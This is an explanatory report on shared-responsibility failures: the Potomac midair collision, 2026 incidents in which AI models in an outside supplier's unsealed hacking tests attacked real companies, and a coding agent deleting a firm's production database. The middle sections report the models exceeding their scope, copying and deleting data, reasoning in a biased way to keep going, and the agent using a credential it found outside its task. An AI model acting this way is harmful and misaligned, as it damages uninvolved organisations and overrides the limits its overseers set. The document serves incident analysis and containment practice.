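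The usual minimum separation between aircraft at this airport is 500 feet vertically or 1.5 miles horizontally. It does not apply under *visual separation*, in which a pilot who can see the other aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it, at whatever distance the pilot judges safe. In good weather, controllers relied mainly on visual separation to keep helicopters and airliners apart, because applying the usual minimum would have caused frequent delays.

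FAA staff told investigators that the routes were "recommended paths" for organising traffic and were not designed to separate aircraft. Others who worked in the same airspace understood them differently.

| Group | What its members understood about Route 4 |
|---|---|
| Army helicopter pilots | Most believed that staying at or below 200 feet kept them clear of airliners |
| Police and medical helicopter operators | The route gave no separation from runway 33, and their rules forbade flying under an airliner on final approach |
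| PSA pilots | Of four interviewed, one knew the routes in detail and two did not know they existed |
| Controllers | Most knew that the route gave no separation, but one on duty that night was unsure |

The charts did little to correct these beliefs. The helicopter chart omitted the airliners' approach paths, and the airliners' charts omitted the helicopter routes. The helicopter chart also labelled the route altitudes "recommended" in one place and "maximum" in another.

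Experience also reassured the Army pilots. One had flown Route 4 about 200 times and had met traffic for runway 33 fewer than ten times. Each time, the tower told him to wait until the other aircraft had landed. An instructor first called this waiting the battalion's procedure, then said that nobody had written it down. Controllers considered it an optional technique.

### How the tolerances used up the gap

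A barometric altimeter calculates height from air pressure, and it can be wrong even when nothing is broken. The instrument has a manufacturing tolerance. On a helicopter, the rotor also pushes air down, which raises the pressure at the sensors and makes the reading too low. The accident helicopter carried external fuel tanks on wing-like supports, and these increased the error from the rotor.

After the accident, NTSB investigators checked the altimeters on three of the battalion's other Black Hawks against true heights, and all three read too low. The Army then calculated how the permitted errors could add up. The table subtracts the Army's figures for a helicopter with tank supports from the 75-foot gap.

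| Step | Feet |
|---|---|
| Airliner's height over the east bank | 275 |
| Helicopter ceiling | 200 |
| Gap between them | 75 |
| Less the altimeter's own error | 20 to 45 |
| Less the error from the rotor and tank supports | 50 |
| Gap left | 5 to −20 |
| Less the height error the Army allowed its pilots | up to 100 |
| Smallest gap left | −95 to −120 |

A negative figure means the helicopter could be above the airliner's path even when every instrument and pilot met the relevant standard. The Army's calculation also included 36 feet for warm air on the day of the tests, which the table leaves out because the night of the accident was cold. The table also does not account for the size of the aircraft or for any airliner flying below the standard path.

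The investigators concluded that the helicopter crew's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so it would have shown roughly 180 feet at the moment of collision, within the limit.

Each allowance made sense to the organisation that set it. An error of 100 feet matters little to an aircraft at several thousand feet, and an Army instructor testified that nobody would expect an error of 50 or 70 feet to be catastrophic. The FAA set a 200-foot ceiling without allowing for altimeter error. Flight tests had measured the extra error from the tank supports, but the Army's operating manual had no correction for it. Crews could not detect this error in their preflight checks because the rotor was stopped.

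The Army brigade told pilots to fly at least 100 feet below a route's maximum altitude, a rule that might have protected the crew. On Route 4, where the maximum was 200 feet, this meant flying no higher than 100 feet above the river. Army procedures also set 100 feet as the lowest permitted height, so a pilot who followed both rules had to fly at exactly 100 feet. Most of the pilots interviewed said they usually flew below 200 feet, and others said they flew at 200.

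### What the crews could see

With so little height between the two paths, safety depended on someone seeing the other aircraft. The controller first told the helicopter crew about the jet nearly two minutes before the collision, when the jet was 6.5 nautical miles (12 km) away. Five airliners were approaching from the south, and through night-vision goggles each looked like a point of light. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, which the controller approved. The pilot had probably picked out the wrong light. Poor radio reception had also removed the word "circling" from the controller's message, so the crew missed a hint that this jet would turn away from the others.

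About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked whether the helicopter crew could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. One of the pilots pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, and the crew never heard the instruction. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight. By then the jet was to his left, outside the field of view of his goggles unless he turned his head.

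The jet's pilots were making a demanding turn towards the runway. City lights behind the helicopter hid it from them until about ten seconds before the collision. Their collision-avoidance system announced "Traffic" 19 seconds before impact, but it does not issue instructions to climb or descend at such a low height, and under PSA's procedures they were not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. They could hear the controller but not the helicopter crew's replies, which were on another frequency. They reacted about one second before impact.

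The helicopter had no built-in traffic warning system. Its crew had access to tablets that could have shown a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots seldom looked at them while flying low, and their helmets could not play the tablets' audio alerts. Incorrect settings also prevented the helicopter from broadcasting its position by ADS-B, a satellite-based tracking system, though the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcasts.

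One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although enough staff were present to divide the work. An automatic alert sounded in the tower 26 seconds before the collision. The same alert is audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions in the preceding half hour, and controllers said it often sounded when there was no real conflict.

### Years of recorded encounters

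Between October 2021 and December 2024, commercial aircraft and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These figures come from radar, which does not show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine, though the 85 closer ones are harder to explain that way.

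Several organisations held part of the evidence.

| Holder | What it had | What it had concluded before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| FAA air traffic organisation | Radar records of close encounters and reports from controllers | It did not routinely combine the radar records to look for patterns |
| Data programme shared by the FAA and industry | 5,328 cockpit traffic warnings caused by helicopters from 2021 to 2024 | Some risk near two bridges, but none identified closer to the airport |
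| PSA Airlines | Pilot reports and recorded flight data | No raised risk of collision with helicopters |
| Army | 24 near-miss reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none near the airport | No recorded hazard on the Washington routes |

The most widely used measure was misleading because it could not detect conflicts at the height where Route 4 met the approach to runway 33. It counted cases in which the collision-avoidance system told a pilot to climb or descend, and the system gives no such instructions close to the ground. Airlines paid most attention to these cases, whose rate near the airport was 13.9 per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7.

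The Army could have learned from its own flight data that helicopters were flying above the route ceiling. In the 13 months before the accident, 49% of the helicopter flights analysed on the northern part of Route 4 went above the ceiling at some point, and military aircraft made 79% of all helicopter flights on the routes near the airport. But the Army examined its Black Hawks' flight data only for maintenance. Defence policy required it to monitor the data for safety as well, and an Army official testified that the Defense Department had declined to fund this.

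### Requests to change the route

The airport's own controllers had identified the exact place of danger before the collision, without the hindsight that makes warnings easy for investigators to find in old data. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* traces the controllers' helicopter working group to an incident in which an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and abandoned its landing. The group formed in 2013 and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway and away from runway 33.

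One member did not know of any formal reply. Another remembered hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no record of the requests or of any answer, so nobody can now establish whether anyone made a decision or who made it.

In 2022 the group proposed a smaller change, based on the FAA's own encounter reports. It wanted the helicopter chart to mark three collision "hotspots", including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's chart office rejected the idea because its specification allowed hotspots only for movements on the ground. The FAA did adopt new boundaries for helicopter zones from the same package, which were intended to reduce noise.

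FAA rules also required regional directors to review each helicopter chart every year, but the agency could produce no record of a review for the Washington chart. In 2022 it started a process for studying risky patterns in air traffic, but stopped it after three months to revise it and had not put it into general use by January 2026.

### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review the route and the available data, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too heavily on visual separation. The other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's workload and missed warnings, and the Army's failure to tell its pilots about altimeter error. The NTSB listed poor data sharing among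 the FAA, aircraft operators and others as a contributing factor.

Investigators made 50 new recommendations. To improve data sharing, they recommended that the FAA adopt standard measures of how close aircraft come to each other and promptly notify those involved in a close encounter. They also recommended that the Department of Transportation's inspector general check whether the FAA's air traffic organisation shares safety data with everyone who needs it, including outside organisations.

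Other recommendations concern *safety management systems*, which organisations use to find hazards, control them and check that the controls work. The Army's system combined flying with workplace and environmental safety, and the Army had not fully put it into practice. The investigators asked the Army to set up a separate system for flying, monitor flight data from helicopters in busy airspace, and find out why pilots were not reporting problems. They also asked for an independent panel to examine safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation.

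### Shared airspace without a shared customer

On Apollo and Mars Climate Orbiter, NASA was the customer for both sides of the faulty interface and could have ordered a change to either. The helicopters and airliners flying over the Potomac had no common customer, so no customer commissioned a system-of-systems hazard analysis, and no contract required the Army to disclose its altimeter errors or the FAA to send the Army its encounter data. AI agents that belong to unrelated firms and meet in an open marketplace are in a similar position.

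The Army battalion had a written agreement with the control tower that required helicopter crews to follow the routes and altitudes on the FAA's chart unless a controller said otherwise. Unlike a NASA interface document, which would have had a field for tolerances, the chart made no allowance for altimeter error and gave no maximum distance from the shore. An Army crew could therefore comply with the agreement as they understood it and still fly into the approach path.

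The FAA came closest to being an integrator, since it drew the route, controlled the traffic and had a duty to review the chart. It therefore partly owned the hazard, but its regional directors, who were responsible on paper, left no evidence that they had exercised that responsibility. The altimeter problem is a clearer case of an interface hazard. The FAA knew how small the gap was and the Army had access to information about the altimeters, but neither compared the two. The investigators found that both had missed the incompatibility between the route's ceiling and the instruments.

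### What changed, and who owns the hazard now

The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the accident. In March 2025 it removed the section of Route 4 beside the airport, and by January 2026 it had removed all of Routes 4 and 6 from the charts. That month, as the Eno Center for Transportation notes, it also issued an interim rule restricting the use of runway 33 when helicopters are operating nearby. These measures are stronger than another warning to look out because they separate the aircraft without relying on a pilot to spot a light. The FAA also added cautionary areas for dense traffic to the Washington chart, much as the controllers had suggested in 2022.

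In August 2025, the Army told Black Hawk pilots to stay 50 feet below any maximum altitude when their helicopters carry the tank supports. That margin covers the error from the supports and rotor but not the altimeter's own error of up to 45 feet. In November, the manufacturer, Sikorsky, sent operators a correction chart. The Army had not added the information to its manuals by late January 2026.

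One possible safeguard was to require aircraft in busy airspace to carry ADS-B receivers. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to begin writing rules that would do this, but repealed the instruction in 2018. The FAA still had no such requirement in January 2026, although one of its officials had told investigators that the agency now supported one.

The FAA is now responsible for the hazard in the sense that it decides where helicopters may fly, and its regional directors must still review the charts. The NTSB asked it to analyse the remaining Washington routes and to change its design rules to separate every helicopter route from airport approaches. The FAA planned to update its helicopter charts nationwide by 29 October 2026 and to publish stricter procedures for designing routes that December.

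Military and civilian operators remain responsible for their own altimeters. The investigators asked the Army to publish the total permitted altimeter error in its operating manuals, which will help pilots stay below an altitude ceiling. An FAA employee choosing that ceiling also needs the figure but may not have the Army's helicopter manuals.

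## The 2026 test incidents at four AI developers using one evaluation supplier

The FAA and the Army never compared what each knew about the gap over the Potomac. Anthropic and its testing supplier, a security company called Irregular, made a similar omission in 2026. Anthropic told its models that the computers they were using in a hacking test had no internet access, but Irregular had left the access open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also broke into real systems from Irregular's test environments. All four developers were Irregular's customers, so unlike the airline and the Army, they and Irregular could have agreed in a contract who was responsible for the hazard.

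### Why developers use outside testers and switch off safeguards

Before releasing a model, AI developers test how well it can hack so they know which safeguards it needs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), outside firms offer an independent assessment and more varied scenarios than the company could build alone. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on several models and returns the results within 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

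Many of these tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information, called the flag. In one of Irregular's scenarios, the model had to help a malicious employee reach sensitive data in a company's live database.

Developers normally protect released models with *classifiers*, separate programs that read a model's inputs and outputs and block prohibited activity, such as writing malware. Classifiers would block the actions that a hacking test is meant to measure, so developers switch them off for these tests. OpenAI (2026) says it does so to measure a model's underlying capability. Anthropic's models kept their safety training during Irregular's tests but ran without classifiers or the usual monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company had largely relied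 on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

### The false statement in the prompt

Anthropic supplied the model and the written instructions for each run (the *prompt*), and Irregular supplied the simulated network. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The model did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither firm noticed until late July.

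The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. In the scenario that Irregular describes, the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, but did not restrict the model to that target.

Models that could not reach their simulated targets searched more widely, found real systems and treated them as part of the exercise. Realistic details were weak evidence that those systems were real, because test designers routinely include such details. The prompt also falsely said that the models had no internet access, which gave them a reason to think that real companies were part of the simulation. This false statement may have done more harm than saying nothing about access, just as the units specification for Mars Climate Orbiter may have done more harm than having no specification.

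Anthropic calls the cause both a "misunderstanding" and a "misconfiguration", which have different remedies. If the firms misunderstood each other, one may have expected the machines to be online and the other offline, and a written agreement would have exposed the difference. If both wanted the machines offline and someone set them up wrongly, only a test would have revealed the error. Neither Anthropic's July report nor Irregular's August findings explain what the firms had told each other.

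Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said in November that a configuration mistake had left the tests without working isolation controls, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). That supports the second explanation. However, the lessons in Irregular's findings include a clearer process for documenting each test's setup and assumptions "to prevent future misunderstandings".

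### What the models did

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In four of the six, the model attacked the same company. The review missed some transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) from other tests with internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in one of these, from a January run. It then widened the search far beyond its hacking tests, to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

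The table combines Anthropic's reports with OpenAI's disclosure and press accounts of the other two developers. EconoTimes describes Meta's case, and *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes Google's.

| Developer and model | When | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |
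| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | April or later | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Anthropic, internal research model | April or later | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
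| Google, Gemini | May | Broke into systems at three companies |
| Meta, unreleased Muse Spark 1.1 | Early July | Gained access to information and changed a website's database |
| OpenAI, unnamed model | Date not given | Broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target and used credentials it found there |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes two other incidents from the same summer that had different causes. In one, OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test and then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access.

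### What either firm could have checked

Trying to load a public web page from inside a test machine would probably have revealed the open connection. Irregular ran the network, so it could have tried this most easily, and Anthropic could have asked to see the result. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs live, would have exposed the problem sooner, and that both firms could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, after the runs had finished. The runs that went wrong each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to stop most of them.

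Irregular argues that monitoring such tests is hard. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security tools also flag much of what happens in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to be attacking something. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that this seems like a problem to solve before offering testing services. Irregular's argument is also weaker for network traffic than for the models' actions. A sealed environment needs no outside connection except the one to the model itself, so any other connection is a fault, whether or not it looks like an attack.

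Irregular might also have caught the shared name. It normally checks that a fictional company does not have the same name as a real one, but it missed this domain, which it says was not widely known. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, because people keep registering new domains. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that repeated checks help only if the overlap arose after Irregular designed the test, and Irregular has not said whether that happened. The shared name would have been harmless if the network had been sealed.

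Outside experts disagreed about how far the incidents called for new practices. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes blocking internet access as one of the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, says the field probably needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt is right about the open internet connection, since finding it required no new technique. Fredrikson's view fits the problem of monitoring a model that is meant to carry out attacks.

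It is unclear who was responsible for making these checks. The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue, lists both Irregular and Anthropic as deployers in the case of the harmful software package. In its July report, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a good approach to repairs, but it does not establish who was supposed to check the network before the tests.

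### Operational failure or reckless model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where *alignment* means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Its models had been trying to win the exercise they were given, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to believe that everything was simulated. It was also encouraged that the internal research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

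Anthropic revised this judgement in a longer assessment on 9 September and identified two faults in the models' behaviour. One was *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. The other was *recklessness*, a readiness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

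Its researchers tested the bias by showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the original run, one item at a time and without context. The copies classified 79% of the items as signs of a real system. During the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers also restarted the model from two points in the run, with stronger hints that the internet was real. It mentioned this possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when the researchers told it outright that it was dealing with a live machine on the public internet. The research model's decision to stop also looked less encouraging, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

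In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models described the environment as simulated before they acted, this time correctly.

The September findings make Anthropic responsible for retraining a model that keeps attacking despite good evidence that its target is real. Irregular could close a network connection, but it could not retrain the model. The incidents therefore only partly fit the definition of an interface hazard. The mismatch between Anthropic's prompt and Irregular's network fits it well, but the recklessness was a fault in the model, which Anthropic could in principle have found alone. Its pre-release tests missed the fault because none combined mixed signals about whether the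 exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

Constantin argues that one misconfigured environment is a problem of supplier management, whereas four developers each losing control of a model would be evidence about what models can do. Irregular similarly says that the name coincidence revealed nothing notable about any particular model, because the real website was easy to break into. Models from four developers got out, which supports both of their accounts of what caused the access. But Anthropic's experiments show that models differ in how they behave after they get out, which a developer can do something about.

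### Irregular's account

Irregular's August findings deal mainly with the name coincidence. Irregular attributes all the public disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario" and says these were "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic's July report describes three different scenarios, only one of which involved a shared name. Woodward told The Record that a shared root cause does not make several events a single incident. A hazard log would record the open connection as one hazard and each break-in as a separate mishap, which the affected organisation needed to hear about.

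Woodward also complained that the findings included no dates, no named owners for the corrective measures and no criteria outsiders could use to check them. The minimum hazard log in MIL-STD-882E also omits named owners.

According to EconoTimes, Lahav told Bloomberg on 3 November that Irregular had been under time pressure and had corrected the configuration the same day. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, because the known incidents ran from January to July. Semafor reported that by August the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tested and did not plan to restore it without a new process for containing them.

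### Who told whom

Anthropic discovered its incidents because another developer had published an unrelated one.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic began reviewing its own tests, stopped all hacking tests and found three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations, reaching two |
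| 29 July | Irregular notified OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI published its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirmed its incident |
| August | Irregular published its findings |
| 9 September | Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its incidents |

The first and last developers to go public did so seven weeks apart. Constantin reports that Irregular told the affected developers in late July, so the private warnings spread much faster than the public ones. In Anthropic's case, the customer warned the supplier instead.

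Each developer could see only its own runs. Irregular served all four, so only it could have noticed that one environment was causing problems for several customers. If anyone had spotted the open connection during Google's tests in May, Irregular could have closed it before Meta's test in July.

In early August a reporter asked Irregular whether any other clients were affected. A spokesperson said the investigation was continuing and declined to give details, as Martin reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Irregular later said it had already told Google by then. Its August findings said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet confirmed anything.

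Irregular said it had timed the release of its findings out of respect for its customers' processes, and customers may reasonably want to investigate before a supplier discusses their tests in public. But the organisations that the models attacked had never agreed to take part. The two that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the break-ins and depended on someone in the supply chain to tell them. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected by its four incidents.

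An independent investigation may eventually settle some of these questions. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation lasting an initial eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's employees, who may share confidential information with it. METR had apparently not published a report on these cases by early December.

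### Anthropic's requirements for partners

On 31 August, Anthropic said it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It has resumed outside hacking tests under these practices and follows them in its own tests. Most of the practices resemble items that NASA's engineers would put in an interface control document or its accompanying verification matrix.

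| Anthropic's practice | Nearest NASA equivalent | What it could have changed in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seal the environment by default, except for the connection to the model | Requirements on each side, under software and data | Both firms would have worked from the same written default |
| Verify the isolation before every evaluation | Verification matrix | Someone would have found the open connection before a model did |
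| Have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real runs | Verification matrix | The same |
| Confirm that the exercise has a solution | Requirements on each side | Models would have had less reason to look elsewhere |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries in the prompt | Purpose and scope; interface responsibilities | The models would have known that other systems were off limits |
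| Monitor each run live against its scope, alert a person and stop the run if it strays | Error detection, under software and data | Someone could have stopped the attacks early |

Verifying the configuration before every evaluation suits this work because testers change the settings between experiments, and a network they sealed last week may be open today. But Anthropic says only that the configuration "should be verified", without naming who must do it. NASA's interface template has the same gap. The practices are addressed to partners, so the job probably falls to them. If so, Anthropic would again be relying on a supplier's word unless it asked for evidence. The practices also have no equivalent of change authority, so a partner could alter the network between evaluations without telling Anthropic.

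They also do not cover how a supplier should warn its other customers. OpenAI said it would review its outside testing, including scope, isolation and requests for internet access, and would set up clearer processes for incident notification as part of that review.

Anthropic allows for tests that need internet access, and will work with the tester to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. Irregular says some tests need this access because real attackers have it, and that a test without it can underestimate what a model would do for them.

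### Boundaries as instructions

Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old wording is true only if someone at another company has configured the network to block access. If it is false, the model may conclude that the internet it can see is fake. The new wording is an instruction that applies even if the network is open.

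Anthropic's experiments offer some support for the change. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier, and never without a reminder. Opus 4.7, which had assumed that the real company was a permitted target, also attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

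In these reruns, the reminder came after the model had already begun a harmful course of action. A rule in the opening prompt might work better, but it might also lose its effect over hundreds of steps. Like any written procedure, the rule is a weak control because it works only if the model follows it.

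## Production incidents in which model, tool and platform had different suppliers

Written safety rules also failed to protect PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working under such rules deleted the company's production database, which held the live data its customers relied on. Anthropic supplied the model (Claude Opus 4.6), Cursor supplied the agent software, and Railway hosted the database. PocketOS, the deployer, had combined them for everyday programming work.

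Two of the four firms have given detailed accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his the next day as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on the command, the kind of credential the agent used and the immediate result. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but includes no reply from either. The article also describes Cursor as Railway's product, which suggests how hard it is for an outsider to tell which firm owns which product.

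### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage on Railway. This required an *access token*, a string of characters that gives whoever holds it permission to act. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command, which deleted the production volume. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

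The backups listed for that volume disappeared too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, rental firms that had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the company still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it on the Sunday. The company's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane made contact. Railway kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. Neither Cooper's statement nor Abdelwahab's article explains why Crane had to wait more than a day.

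### What each firm assumed

| Question | What PocketOS assumed | What its supplier assumed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far did the token reach? | A token made for managing web domains could not delete a database | Railway: customers would pick a token with the right reach | It could do anything its owner could do, across the whole account |
| Did deletion need confirmation? | Something would stand between a command and the loss of live data | Railway: a request with a valid token was intentional | The command took effect at once, with no undo |
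| Where were the backups? | They would survive the loss of the volume | Railway: customers would keep a separate copy in case they deleted the volume | The customer's backups vanished from view with the volume, but Railway held others off-site |
| What could the agent's instructions enforce? | The safety rules would restrain the agent | Cursor: users would review commands before they ran | The rules could influence the model but could not block a command |

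Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that they could not, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that the creation process did not make this option obvious. Railway's current documentation, *Public API*, supports part of each account. A customer can limit a token to one workspace, or to one environment within a project, so a token for staging alone should not have reached the production volume. But customers cannot limit which actions are allowed by the tokens they create in Railway's dashboard, so PocketOS could not have used the dashboard to create a token that only managed domains.

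The dispute over backups is similar. Railway's *Backups* page lists among its caveats that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Crane calls this "buried", though he could have found it before he needed it. Railway's guide to Postgres, a widely used database, is clearer. It says that backups guard against mistakes in the data, and that a customer who wants protection against losing the volume should export a separate copy. Neither page mentions the off-site backups that eventually saved him.

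Crane asked the agent afterwards why it had deleted the volume. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane presents this as a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The reply is more useful as a record of the rules. The rule it quoted from Cursor's instructions prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion.

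According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, the agent needs a person's approval for each terminal command by default, though users can turn this off. Crane does not say which setting his company, PocketOS, used. Much of the responsibility moves to PocketOS if someone approved the command without understanding it or if the company had turned approvals off, and to Cursor if its control failed.

### The cheapest place to stop it

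Railway could have prevented the loss most easily. It already gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, but not one made through its API. It only had to extend that safeguard to the API, and it did so within a week. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, attributes the change to this incident.

Abdelwahab defends the old design because customers' automated scripts relied on Railway carrying out their commands once they had authenticated. This is a fair objection to the confirmation step Crane wanted, since a script cannot answer a question sent to someone's phone. It does not apply to a two-day delay, because the script gets the same reply as before and the data stays recoverable in the meantime. The delay also works whatever caused the mistake and whichever model made it, much as the wholesaler in the clinic example could have made repeated confirmations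 harmless for every customer.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, as Crane did, and it doesn't protect against an agent that erases the records inside a volume without deleting the volume itself. PocketOS could have protected itself in both cases by keeping a recent copy with another company. That would also have been cheap, but every Railway customer would have to think of it separately, whereas Railway could protect them all with one change.

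Cursor and Anthropic were less able to prevent this loss. Cursor could stop a command and ask about it, but it could not know that a string of letters and digits identified a live database. Anthropic could train later models to be more careful with credentials they come across, which would make such mistakes rarer but would not limit the damage from any one of them.

### Blame and repairs

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that failed and Railway for its tokens, backups and API. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they exposed all its customers. He put off the question of the model's responsibility and said little about his own company's decision to keep a powerful token in a file. In a statement to ABC News, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and an old part of the API that lacked the delay. Abdelwahab went further than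 Cooper, his chief executive, in admitting that the process for creating tokens had led the customer towards too much access. Tom's Hardware read his article as accepting some blame.

Besides delaying deletions, Railway now delays the deletion of a volume's backups. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers choose tokens. In December 2026 the dashboard still offered no token limited to one kind of operation, and the *Backups* page still carried its old caveat about wiping a volume. Customers cannot easily tell whether the page is out of date or the new delay does not cover every case. Railway tells developers that the API's *schema*, its formal list of commands and their formats, "is the contract". A schema shows how to write a deletion command, but a customer also needs to know whether the deletion can be undone and for how long, which an interface control document would have a place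 to record.

Cursor has since changed its approval settings, though it does not connect the changes with PocketOS. Cursor's *Run Modes* records that on 22 May it stopped offering new users the "Ask Every Time" mode, although they can still get the same effect with other settings. A week later, Cursor began recommending Auto-review, which runs many commands in a *sandbox*, a restricted space with limited access to files and the internet, and sends the others to a second AI model that decides whether they may proceed. Railway's address is not on the sandbox's default list of permitted sites, so a command like the one at PocketOS would normally go to the second model. Cursor warns that this model can make mistakes, and it may have no more information about the volume than the agent had.

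Since 1 October, users have also been able to make the agent ask before it reads files outside its project. This setting might keep it from finding a stray token, but it is off by default. PocketOS has announced no change to how it stores tokens. Crane said he still used AI every day, and told ABC News that he had "thought we were protected".

### Stolen tokens from the Drift chat agent

At PocketOS, the agent misused its own deployer's token. In August 2025, outsiders stole tokens that hundreds of companies had entrusted to a supplier, Salesloft. Salesloft makes sales software and owned Drift, a chat agent that answers visitors on a company's website. Many customers connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records, so that the agent could look up contacts and save new ones.

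An administrator at the customer approves such a connection once, and Salesforce then issues a *delegated token* to Drift. The token lets Drift, or anyone else who obtains it, act in the customer's Salesforce account within the permissions granted, without a password or a second login check. Even if a customer guarded its own accounts carefully, the safety of its records therefore depended on how securely Salesloft stored the token. The chat agent did not malfunction, and a better model would not have prevented the incident.

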